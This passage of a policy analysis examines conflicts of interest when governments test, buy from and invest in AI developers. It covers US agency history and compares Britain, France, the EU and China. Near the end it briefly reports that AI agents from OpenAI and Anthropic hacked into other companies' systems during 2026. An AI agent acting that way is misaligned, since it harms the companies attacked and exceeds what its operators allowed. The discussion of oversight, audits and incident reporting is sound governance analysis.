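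Eric Biber, a law professor, applied similar reasoning to American environmental agencies in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argued that agencies neglect goals that are hard to measure, especially when those goals interfere with the agency's main purpose. He also warned that splitting an agency may only move the conflict to a higher level, because somebody still has to choose between the goals.

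This theory works best when tasks compete for time and share no useful information. The Federal Reserve is a counterexample. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012) recounts that its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, told Congress in 2010 that supervising banks gave the central bank knowledge it needed to set interest rates and lend in a crisis. Critics replied that the Federal Reserve might be tempted to use interest rates to protect weak banks and hide its own mistakes as their supervisor. Congress let the Federal Reserve keep supervising banks. CAISI and the Pentagon might likewise learn a lot from each other, and separating them would make that harder.

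### Do agencies with mixed roles perform worse?

Christopher Carrigan tested the idea on 144 US federal agencies. He used scores from George W. Bush's White House budget office, which rated government programmes out of 100 on how well they met their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 47.9 on average. The other 106, which either only regulated or did not regulate at all, averaged 56.9. If the two groups performed equally well, a difference that large would appear by chance less than 2% of the time.

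The gap was still about 9.5 points after Carrigan accounted for each agency's funding and political leaning, and about the same when he compared agencies within the same department. He also checked whether combining any two kinds of work had this effect, and found no significant difference in five of six other types of programme. The problem therefore does not seem to be that busy agencies perform badly in all their work.

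These agencies scored about the same on measurable work and on regulating, with about 48 on one and 49 on the other. That fits poorly with the theory that measurable work crowds out regulation, under which they should have done well at the first and badly at the second. It looks more like a general loss of focus, closer to what Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole describe.

The scores have a political bias, too. Agencies with a conservative reputation scored much better under a Republican White House, though Carrigan adjusted for this. Congress may also give mixed roles to agencies whose work was already difficult, which would make combining roles look more harmful than it is.

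### How regulators treat publicly owned facilities

A government that tests a company it partly owns is regulating itself to some degree. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) examines full self-regulation by government, comparing public and private facilities that do the same work under the same US laws. The air pollution data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and the drinking water data cover 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013. The comparisons adjust for size, past violations, local incomes and other differences.

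| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after an air breach | Almost no difference | No |
| Fine after an air breach | About 20% less likely | Yes |
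| Formal action after a water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

There is fairly strong evidence that public facilities break the rules more often, but the evidence that regulators go easy on them comes mainly from the fines. Konisky and Teodoro argue that a fine on a public hospital takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and that a regulator cannot credibly threaten to close the Navy. Public bodies also have allies who can get a decision overturned. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost repeated court and agency decisions over its Tellico Dam, then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

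Not all researchers think public managers disregard enforcement. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* that nonfinancial motives may lead some facility managers to respond more strongly to regulators. Konisky and Teodoro's finding about air violations also lost statistical significance when they included every type of facility.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be much weaker ownership than a city's control of its water utility. Private investors would bear 95% of any fine, managers could still raise prices or find new capital, and the company could go bankrupt. The comparison fits Senator Sanders's proposal for half ownership better. But the AI case could be worse than those in the study in one respect, because one cabinet secretary could oversee both CAISI and the government's shares, whereas federal and state environmental agencies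 mostly regulate facilities that belong to local governments.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954, Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and ensuring its safety. Critics came to believe that the commission was putting promotion ahead of safety. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own specialists expressed doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to stop a reactor from melting down. The hearings also revealed that managers had discouraged them from raising such concerns.

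The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. The act gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The new regulator opened in January 1975 with much of the commission's regulatory staff.

Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new agency. The split had removed the formal conflict but could not quickly change how inspectors had learned to think. Beyond that, the split's effect on safety is hard to judge, because there was only one such regulator and nobody knows how the old commission would have performed after 1974.

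The commission is a good parallel for CAISI in one way, since both were told to promote a technology and to look for its dangers. But the commission had far more power, because a company needed its licence to run a reactor, while a developer can release a model without ever showing it to CAISI.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the oil regulator that failed to prevent the Deepwater Horizon disaster, is the best-known recent example of an agency with conflicting roles. In 1982 Interior Secretary James Watt gave it the job of both collecting oil and gas revenue and overseeing offshore drilling. It was also responsible for developing offshore energy. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and the well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico.

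Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, blames the merger for creating a dangerous conflict. He writes that MMS broke its own rules when it issued deepwater permits, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft regulations that suited them. A month after the explosion, Ken Salazar, then interior secretary, said that the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and that the government must divide them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). The Interior Department moved the revenue work to a new office in October 2010 and gave safety regulation and energy development to separate bureaus a year later.

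Carrigan disputes this explanation in *Captured by Disaster?* (2014) and his earlier dissertation. MMS had largely kept its revenue collectors, based mainly in Colorado, apart from its offshore regulators, based mainly in Louisiana, so the inspectors had little reason to think about royalties. Carrigan puts more weight on politics. Presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more offshore oil, and years with few large spills made deep drilling seem safe. A separate regulator would have faced the same pressure.

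Other evidence supports him. *Why Agencies Fail*, an essay on a Middlebury College website, argues that when MMS sped up permits, it was doing what Gulf-region members of Congress expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the national commission that investigated the spill called "failure of industry management" the clear root cause, but the group also blames the oil industry's long influence over a weak agency.

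The agency's ethics problems do not fit the revenue explanation very well either. Time's *The Minerals Management Service* describes an inspector general's finding that staff in Louisiana had accepted gifts from oil companies. Their manager explained that inspectors and oil workers went skeet shooting together. An inspector who takes a gift has become too friendly with the people he inspects and is not trying to protect the Treasury's income. Testers at CAISI who work closely with a few developers for years could also become too friendly with them.

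Carrigan's argument is more convincing about revenue than about energy development. The people who leased new areas for drilling worked in the same offshore programme as those who regulated the drilling, so distance could not have kept them apart. Politics may explain why development came first, as he argues, but the agency's structure probably made it easier to put development first.

The Commerce Department has already split up its agencies. CAISI is inside NIST, the export control bureau is separate, and neither manages the Intel shares. This resembles the Interior Department after the 2010 reforms more than before them. But in both cases one secretary is still in charge of everything, and a conflict over OpenAI would arise at that level. If Carrigan is right, the president's wishes would matter even more. A president who wanted models released quickly could put pressure on testers in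 any department.

The closest match to MMS may be in chip exports. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department's export control bureau approves sales of certain AI chips to China case by case, and the seller must pass on part of the proceeds to the government. Mint estimated the government's share at 15 to 20%. At that rate, the Treasury gets $150 million to $200 million if the bureau approves a $1 billion sale, and nothing if it refuses on security grounds. The bureau does not keep the money, just as MMS inspectors did not keep the royalties. But the revenue lost by refusing a sale is clear in every case, while officials can only estimate the benefit to national security.

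## How Britain, France, the European Union and China divide the roles

Other governments have to assign the same three roles, and the boundaries between them keep changing. Britain rearranged its testers and investors in July 2026. France buys from and partly owns Mistral AI, so it is the best place to look for one state acting as evaluator, buyer and investor at once. The European Union has no army, but its evaluator has legal powers. In China, the authority that registers AI models has ties to a fund that owns part of a developer.

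### Britain

UK AISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, much as CAISI does. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was also responsible for attracting AI companies to Britain. DSIT announced the two kinds of work together in a February 2025 press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which gave the institute its present name and reported a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. A July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covered information sharing with UK AISI, the use of OpenAI's models in public services and investment in data centres.

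The same department therefore tested the companies and sought investment from them. A developer could disappoint it by cancelling an investment, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it pulled out of a planned data centre campus and blamed regulation and energy prices, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. There is no sign that this softened a test. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) described the interest this aroused in other countries. The report is only modest evidence of independence, because a finding that a model is powerful can also advertise it.

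Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and broke up DSIT almost at once. Responsibility for UK AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. The conflict within DSIT has moved to the Cabinet Office, which now oversees the people who look for faults in AI models and also leads the effort to get civil servants to use them.

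Britain's public investor is the Sovereign AI Fund, which DSIT launched in April 2026 with £500 million. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that control of the fund is now split between the Cabinet Office and the business department. Consistent with that report, both departments put their names to the fund's latest investment in November. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds his post jointly in the two departments. He therefore has a part in testing, public adoption and investment, but not in buying for the armed forces.

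Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, promised that the fund's investment committee would decide "free from political interference", in a speech the government published as *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*. That protects the choice of companies from ministers but does not separate the fund from the testers. Some of the fund's staff came from UK AISI, according to IT Pro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*, and TechRound (2026) also named staff from the institute and DSIT who were involved. Neither publication is an official source. Former testers would help a fund judge whether a model is as good as its developer claims, but they might also know things that a company's rivals disclosed only for testing. An information barrier, which stops one part of government from passing a company's secrets to another, would deal with that, but the fund's launch announcements do not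 describe one.

The fund offers a company up to £10 million in return for shares, and up to a million hours of computing time on specialised chips. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* also lists "early procurement opportunities" and "independent product validation". The state could therefore be a start-up's shareholder, its customer and the source of the validation it shows to other customers. The release does not name the validator. If it were UK AISI, the institute would be assessing products from companies that a fund in its own department had invested in. The fund's website, UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups*, lists "Trust, Safety & Assurance" among its priorities and cites UK AISI as a reason to start such a company in Britain. Some of the fund's investments may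 therefore be in firms that sell tests.

These sums are too small to create a frontier developer on their own. Running 114 chips continuously for a year provides about a million chip-hours, and Meta reported using about 31 million to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. The fund can still take a small part in a big venture, as it has with Ineffable Intelligence, a model developer led by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, including $20 million (less than 2%) from the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank. The Sovereign AI Fund also invested in the round.

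Ineffable is the British company most likely to have the state as tester, buyer and investor, but UK AISI has not announced a test of its models, and the Ministry of Defence has not announced a purchase. The state already invests in one company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, and tests the models of another. The fund has invested in Isomorphic Labs, and UK AISI tests Google DeepMind's models. Isomorphic designs drugs, so a bad test result for a Google chatbot would hardly affect its value. Most of the fund's other investments are even further from frontier models. In November it joined a funding round of more than £500 million for the chip designer Fractile. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) presented the investment as a way to reduce reliance on foreign technology.

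Money also flows from the companies to the government. In October 2026 ministers announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI in a package that included a new biosecurity programme. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give that programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The programme will get less than that in public money, £165 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by the industry body techUK. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, and UK AISI does not depend on them. But a minister responding to a damaging test result for an OpenAI or Anthropic model would be dealing with a donor to one of the government's main AI projects.

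People also move between government and the AI companies. Reid (2026) reported in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, now leads international affairs at Anthropic and praised the biosecurity programme on its behalf. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed Jade Leung, who had once led OpenAI's governance team, as its chief technology officer. Testers need this kind of experience, and few people outside the companies have it. Leung was also the prime minister's AI adviser, so she had to advise on all of AI policy while helping to run the tests.

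### The Ministry of Defence

The Ministry of Defence buys AI for the British armed forces and answers to the defence secretary, so in Britain the buyer is more separate than the investor. The ministry has its own assurance rules, set out in JSP 936, a directive of November 2024. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their part of the ministry and requires teams to manage a system's risks from design to retirement, with more scrutiny where the risks are greater. It covers ethics and law as well as reliability. Civilian evaluators have no veto under these rules, and the ministry decides whether a system is dependable enough.

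UK AISI and the Ministry of Defence do work together. When DSIT renamed the institute, it announced that the institute would assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research organisation. This lets military scientists see the institute's methods directly, as the TRAINS Taskforce does in the United States. The announcement covered threats from AI, such as help with chemical weapons, and included no commitment to check models before the ministry buys them.

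### Britain's dependence on American permission

In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI before American officials had reviewed them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated aim was to make sure the models were secure before partners such as Britain received them.

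Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. UK AISI disclosed in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to it. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the new restriction as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

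Access improved in October. Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. He also conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI and has more than 100 technical staff, but its money and staff don't help much if a foreign government can ask the developers to wait, and no British law requires the companies to hand over a model.

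### France

Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, is France's best-known model developer. The French state is a customer and shareholder of Mistral, but its role as a tester of the company's models is much less developed.

France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral AI on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026. All the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and several public bodies under the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission, can use Mistral's models, software and staff, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The agreement runs for three years at an undisclosed price, according to the French industry magazine L'Usine Nouvelle, as cited in The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*. Possible uses include transcription, translation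 and help with analysing documents.

The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement and answers to the armed forces minister. Mistral will adapt its models to military data and install them on French infrastructure, which should give the ministry more control than it would have over a service on a foreign company's servers. The ministry had some experience of changing models before it signed with Mistral, because staff regularly replace the open-weight models that run its general-purpose platform, GenIAl. The platform had more than 100,000 users by the end of 2025. Neither the ministry nor Mistral would say whether Mistral's proprietary models would be added to GenIAl, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026).

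France is also trying to make its suppliers replaceable. In November 2026 the arms procurement agency, the DGA, was rewriting its contract clauses to require open architectures that can incorporate AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). If the clauses work, an officer who finds a fault in one company's model could switch to another and keep the weapon system around it. The clauses would also give AMIAD a small conflict of interest, because it would supply AI while managing a competitor's contract.

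France invests through Bpifrance, its public investment bank. Bpifrance joined Mistral's first funding round in June 2023 and, according to Mistral, invested again in September 2025, in a €1.7 billion round that valued the company at €11.7 billion. Mistral's announcement did not give the size of Bpifrance's stake. The state and the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution, own Bpifrance in roughly equal parts, and the economy ministry is its main link to the government.

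France's evaluator is INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government announced in January 2025. It has no legal identity of its own and is a network of four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of digital experts who serve several ministries. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it together with a directorate of the economy ministry.

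The economy ministry is therefore involved in both testing and investment. The prime minister's side is also linked to the buyer. In January 2025, as armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu said publicly that he wanted the military to use Mistral's products. By the time the armed forces ministry signed the agreement, he was prime minister and oversaw the secretariat that helps steer INESIA. An INESIA official who found a serious flaw in a Mistral model would have reported through one route to a ministry connected with a shareholder, and through the other to the politician who had publicly supported the purchase.

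It is harder to show that INESIA has tested Mistral's models for the French state. The closest public example is a joint exercise by the international network of AI safety institutes, published in 2025. Singapore led it, and France, Britain, the EU and others took part. They tested two open-weight models, including Mistral Large, in ten languages to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in the other languages. The exercise was research into testing methods on a model anyone could download, not a check for the army. INESIA has no power to delay a release.

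France holds all three roles towards one company, Mistral, though it counts as a tester only in a loose sense. The clearest sign of a conflict came in November 2023, five months after Bpifrance first invested, when the French government joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding obligations for foundation models in the EU's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it at the time. But France's stake cannot fully explain its position, because Germany and Italy took the same position without owning any of Mistral. All three governments wanted European developers to catch up with American ones, and they might have opposed the rules even if Bpifrance had never invested.

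### The European Union

France and its partners lost most of that argument. The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The office is part of the Commission's digital department, answers to the commissioners, and has the legal powers that its British, French and American counterparts lack.

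To enforce the rules, the office first asks a provider for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the office suspects that a very capable model poses a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access through the ordinary programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk and, in a serious case, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

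It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Refusing access to a model is itself an offence, so a company cannot simply stop cooperating with the testers, as it could with CAISI or UK AISI, though it could keep the model off the European market.

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a company like Mistral sells a model to both banks and the army, the commercial model therefore stays under the AI Office's rules. A version that it trains on military data for AMIAD, and that nobody else uses, very probably falls outside those rules, which leaves the French armed forces ministry to judge it.

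The EU has no defence buyer comparable with the Pentagon, and national ministries buy their own systems. The European Defence Fund pays for joint research and development, but the resulting equipment belongs to national forces or companies. The AI Office therefore avoids one conflict of interest, because the Commission has no armed forces that need the models it evaluates.

The European Commission has a conflict of interest as an investor because it wants visible success from the projects it funds. It helps pay for supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body with member states and private partners. In April 2025 it set out a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. It mainly funds machines and gives developers time on them, so it gains little if a particular company's shares rise. Mistral, which the Commission's AI Office can now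 fine, thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC machine in Italy, for their resources and help when it released its first model in September 2023.

The office's mandate, like CAISI's, covers both testing and promotion. It has units for safety and compliance, and others for promoting AI research and innovation. But an official in Brussels who wanted to go easy on a European developer would find it harder to do so quietly, because the law sets out the duties and a company can challenge a decision in the EU's Court of Justice. A member of the public who thinks the office has been too lenient has no comparable way to challenge it.

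### China

China's interim measures, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launching a public generative AI service that can influence public opinion. The CAC is the internet regulator and also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

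Under a technical standard published in February 2024, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions for the assessment, covering 31 kinds of risk, from violations of "core socialist values" to discrimination and privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything. Much of the test concerns what the model may say in public, so a pass is weak evidence about whether it can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

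The measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A military unit can therefore install an unregistered model. The effect is much like that of the AI Act's exclusion, but the Chinese rule depends on whether the public can use the service and does not mention the armed forces.

State investment in China is much larger than in Europe and spread over more bodies. The third phase of the national chip fund started in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) and the Ministry of Finance as its largest shareholder. In January 2025, that fund helped set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan. Cities also invest. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, now called Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 model CAISI tested.

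The most direct link between roles involves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. One of those bodies is an investment fund that the CAC helped to establish. ByteDance later registered its chatbot, Doubao, with the CAC. The CAC thus decides whether ByteDance's products reach the public and also has a connection to a seat on its subsidiary's board. That seat matters far more for control than the 1% stake. The Intel deal, by contrast, gave the US government a much larger stake but no board seat.

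The buyer is the People's Liberation Army, which answers to the Central Military Commission. Xi also chairs the commission, so the chains of command for testing and buying meet only at his level. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 2,800 AI-related Chinese military contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that many of the frequent winners were private firms with no declared state ownership. Reuters found about a dozen military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models.

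Such notices give outsiders limited information. A tender shows what a unit wanted, but it may not lead to a working system. The army can also download an open-weight model for free without a contract, and secret purchases do not appear on public websites. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist, saying it had helped to modernise the Chinese military. The company replied that the decision had no factual basis. Outsiders can establish that the company has public investors and registered products, but without the underlying evidence they have only the US government's word for its military work.

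### The four systems compared

| | Evaluator | Defence buyer | Public investor | A known link between roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | UK AISI, under the Cabinet Office; voluntary access | Ministry of Defence | Sovereign AI Fund, reportedly under the Cabinet Office and the business department; British Business Bank | UK AISI works with the defence ministry's laboratory |
| France | INESIA, under the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry; no power to compel | Armed forces ministry, through AMIAD and the DGA | Bpifrance, linked to the economy ministry | The state is both a customer and a shareholder of Mistral |
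| European Union | AI Office, under the Commission; can demand access and impose fines | None; member states buy | Commission, through EuroHPC | Mistral used a EuroHPC machine before the AI Office existed |
| China | CAC, under a Party commission; registration is compulsory for public services | People's Liberation Army, under the Central Military Commission | National and city funds | A fund linked to the CAC has an interest in a ByteDance subsidiary |

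An evaluator's legal power does not depend on its independence from investors. The CAC and the AI Office can both stop a product, but only the CAC has a link to a developer's board. UK AISI and INESIA cannot compel anyone, and each has a superior with some connection to public investment. A government that wanted a stronger evaluator could copy the EU's access powers without changing ownership arrangements.

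In all four systems, the civilian rules do not cover military use, so defence officials judge the models they want to buy. Secrecy and expertise are good reasons for this arrangement, but it means that strict civilian testing, even the EU's, offers no assurance about a targeting system.

Four cases are far too few to show whether any of these arrangements produces more honest tests, especially since the four differ so much in how many developers they have and how much they disclose. Britain's overlaps are easy to list partly because its departments publish press releases, and the shorter Chinese list does not mean that China has fewer. Better evidence would come from comparing how one evaluator treats a developer before and after the evaluator's government buys shares in it. Britain may supply a partial case if Ineffable Intelligence submits a model to UK AISI. The state will have been a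 shareholder from the start, and Google DeepMind, in the same city, could serve as the comparison.

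## Who coordinates the US agencies, and who checks them

On 4 October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate the American agencies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

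### The force's charter

Trump's post set no deadline and did not say what powers the force would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported on 15 October that the force had adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for reporting to the president. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. It has to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

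It is less clear what the force may recommend. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the force will look for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers. But Hindustan Times reports that the force will also consider whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches and attempts to get past their safeguards. That duty would probably require a new law.

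At its first meeting, the task force set up three committees. Michael leads one on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The published accounts of the charter and the meeting do not mention military purchasing or the government's shareholdings. The task force seems to coordinate how the government responds to AI risks and talks to companies, so nobody is yet accountable for the strategy behind those shareholdings.

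The force also commissioned a risk study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Clayton said that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, would lead it. Most of the council comes from the industry it will assess. Fortune (2026) reported that the members Trump appointed in March included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Safra Catz of Oracle were also appointed, and both their companies have agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) counted only one university scientist among the appointees. The executives know the technology well, but a finding that models are hard to control could hurt their businesses.

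### Who has a seat

Trump's post named only the force's four leaders, and press accounts differ on who else belongs to it. Hindustan Times, describing the charter, adds two members and two outside participants. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The accounts are compatible if each lists only some of the members. Bessent's place is less certain than Vance's because the reported charter list does not include him.

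| Person | Place in the force | Connection to the three roles |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Chair | Oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA |
| Emil Michael | Vice chair | Oversees Pentagon offices that buy AI and finance companies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Vice chair | None |
| Scott Kupor | Vice chair | None |
| JD Vance | Member | None directly |
| Pete Hegseth | Member, by the reported charter | Heads the department that buys the models and contains the NSA |
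| Scott Bessent | Member, by Carter's account | Discussed a stake in OpenAI; helps run the testing framework |
| David Sacks, Condoleezza Rice | Outside participants | None in government |

None of these accounts lists Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick or CAISI as a member. The White House has not published a full list, so a Commerce official may attend, but the department has no leader on the force and runs none of its committees. This is a large change from June, when Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) put Lutnick first among the officials running AI policy. By then, the White House had already sent its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to 15 officials, including the Treasury secretary and the personnel director, but not to Lutnick.

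Buying is the best represented of the three roles, through Michael and Hegseth. Clayton's office is also a buyer, since it joined the Pentagon in seeking a test harness for AI models. Michael also represents investment, as does Bessent if he is a member. But Commerce, the most active investor, appears to be missing.

The NSA is the main representative of testing on the force, and its superiors also buy models. This fits the force's agenda poorly because biosecurity is one of the three subjects of its risk study, and biosecurity testing is CAISI's work. CAISI's staff could still advise the force informally, but they would have no recognised way to object if the force ignored them.

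According to CNA, Michael's job on the committee includes developing ways for companies to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". He also oversees the Pentagon's AI buyers and wrote the memo against Anthropic. A company that found a weakness in its own model would therefore report it through a system designed by one of its largest potential customers. Companies are more likely to report problems early if the people who receive the reports cannot use them in a contract dispute.

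The Pentagon has its own coordinating body, the AI Futures Steering Committee. Under US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, and its members include the AI office, the comptroller and the under secretary for intelligence. It covers only one department, but Congress would have to change the law to abolish it. The Super Intelligence Force may not last beyond its report, since the White House said it had established the group for 120 days. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the group lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

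### The White House accord

Trump presented the force as a follow-up to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Executives from Google, xAI, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord. Microsoft did not, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI and supplies the Pentagon.

The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to work to stop their tools from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that their executives pledged to meet regularly to set best practices.

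The first deadlines came on 3 December, when members of the force met the signatories. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

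The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas" that nobody has fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Semafor. The order of the dates is also awkward, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against, and its board committee could review compliance on the day those standards are due.

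Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the December meeting "adds heft" to an agreement that is still nonbinding. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the government probably cannot take a signatory to court just for never hiring an auditor.

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Either would need to show that a company had broken an existing law. The FTC can pursue companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against one that advertised a successful audit that never took place. The force has told companies to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government could back up that warning with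 export controls or by withholding contracts, as it did with Anthropic. Officials could use those powers whether or not a company has signed the accord, even against a signatory that had kept every promise.

Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and has pointed to how it and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the financial industry. The comparison is useful, but the accord lacks safeguards that financial auditing has. Listed companies choose and pay their own auditors, much as the AI companies will, but the law requires the audit, and a separate oversight board inspects the auditors and can punish them. None of the milestones announced in December requires an AI company to publish its auditor's findings or give them to CAISI.

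### The undisclosed safety arrangements

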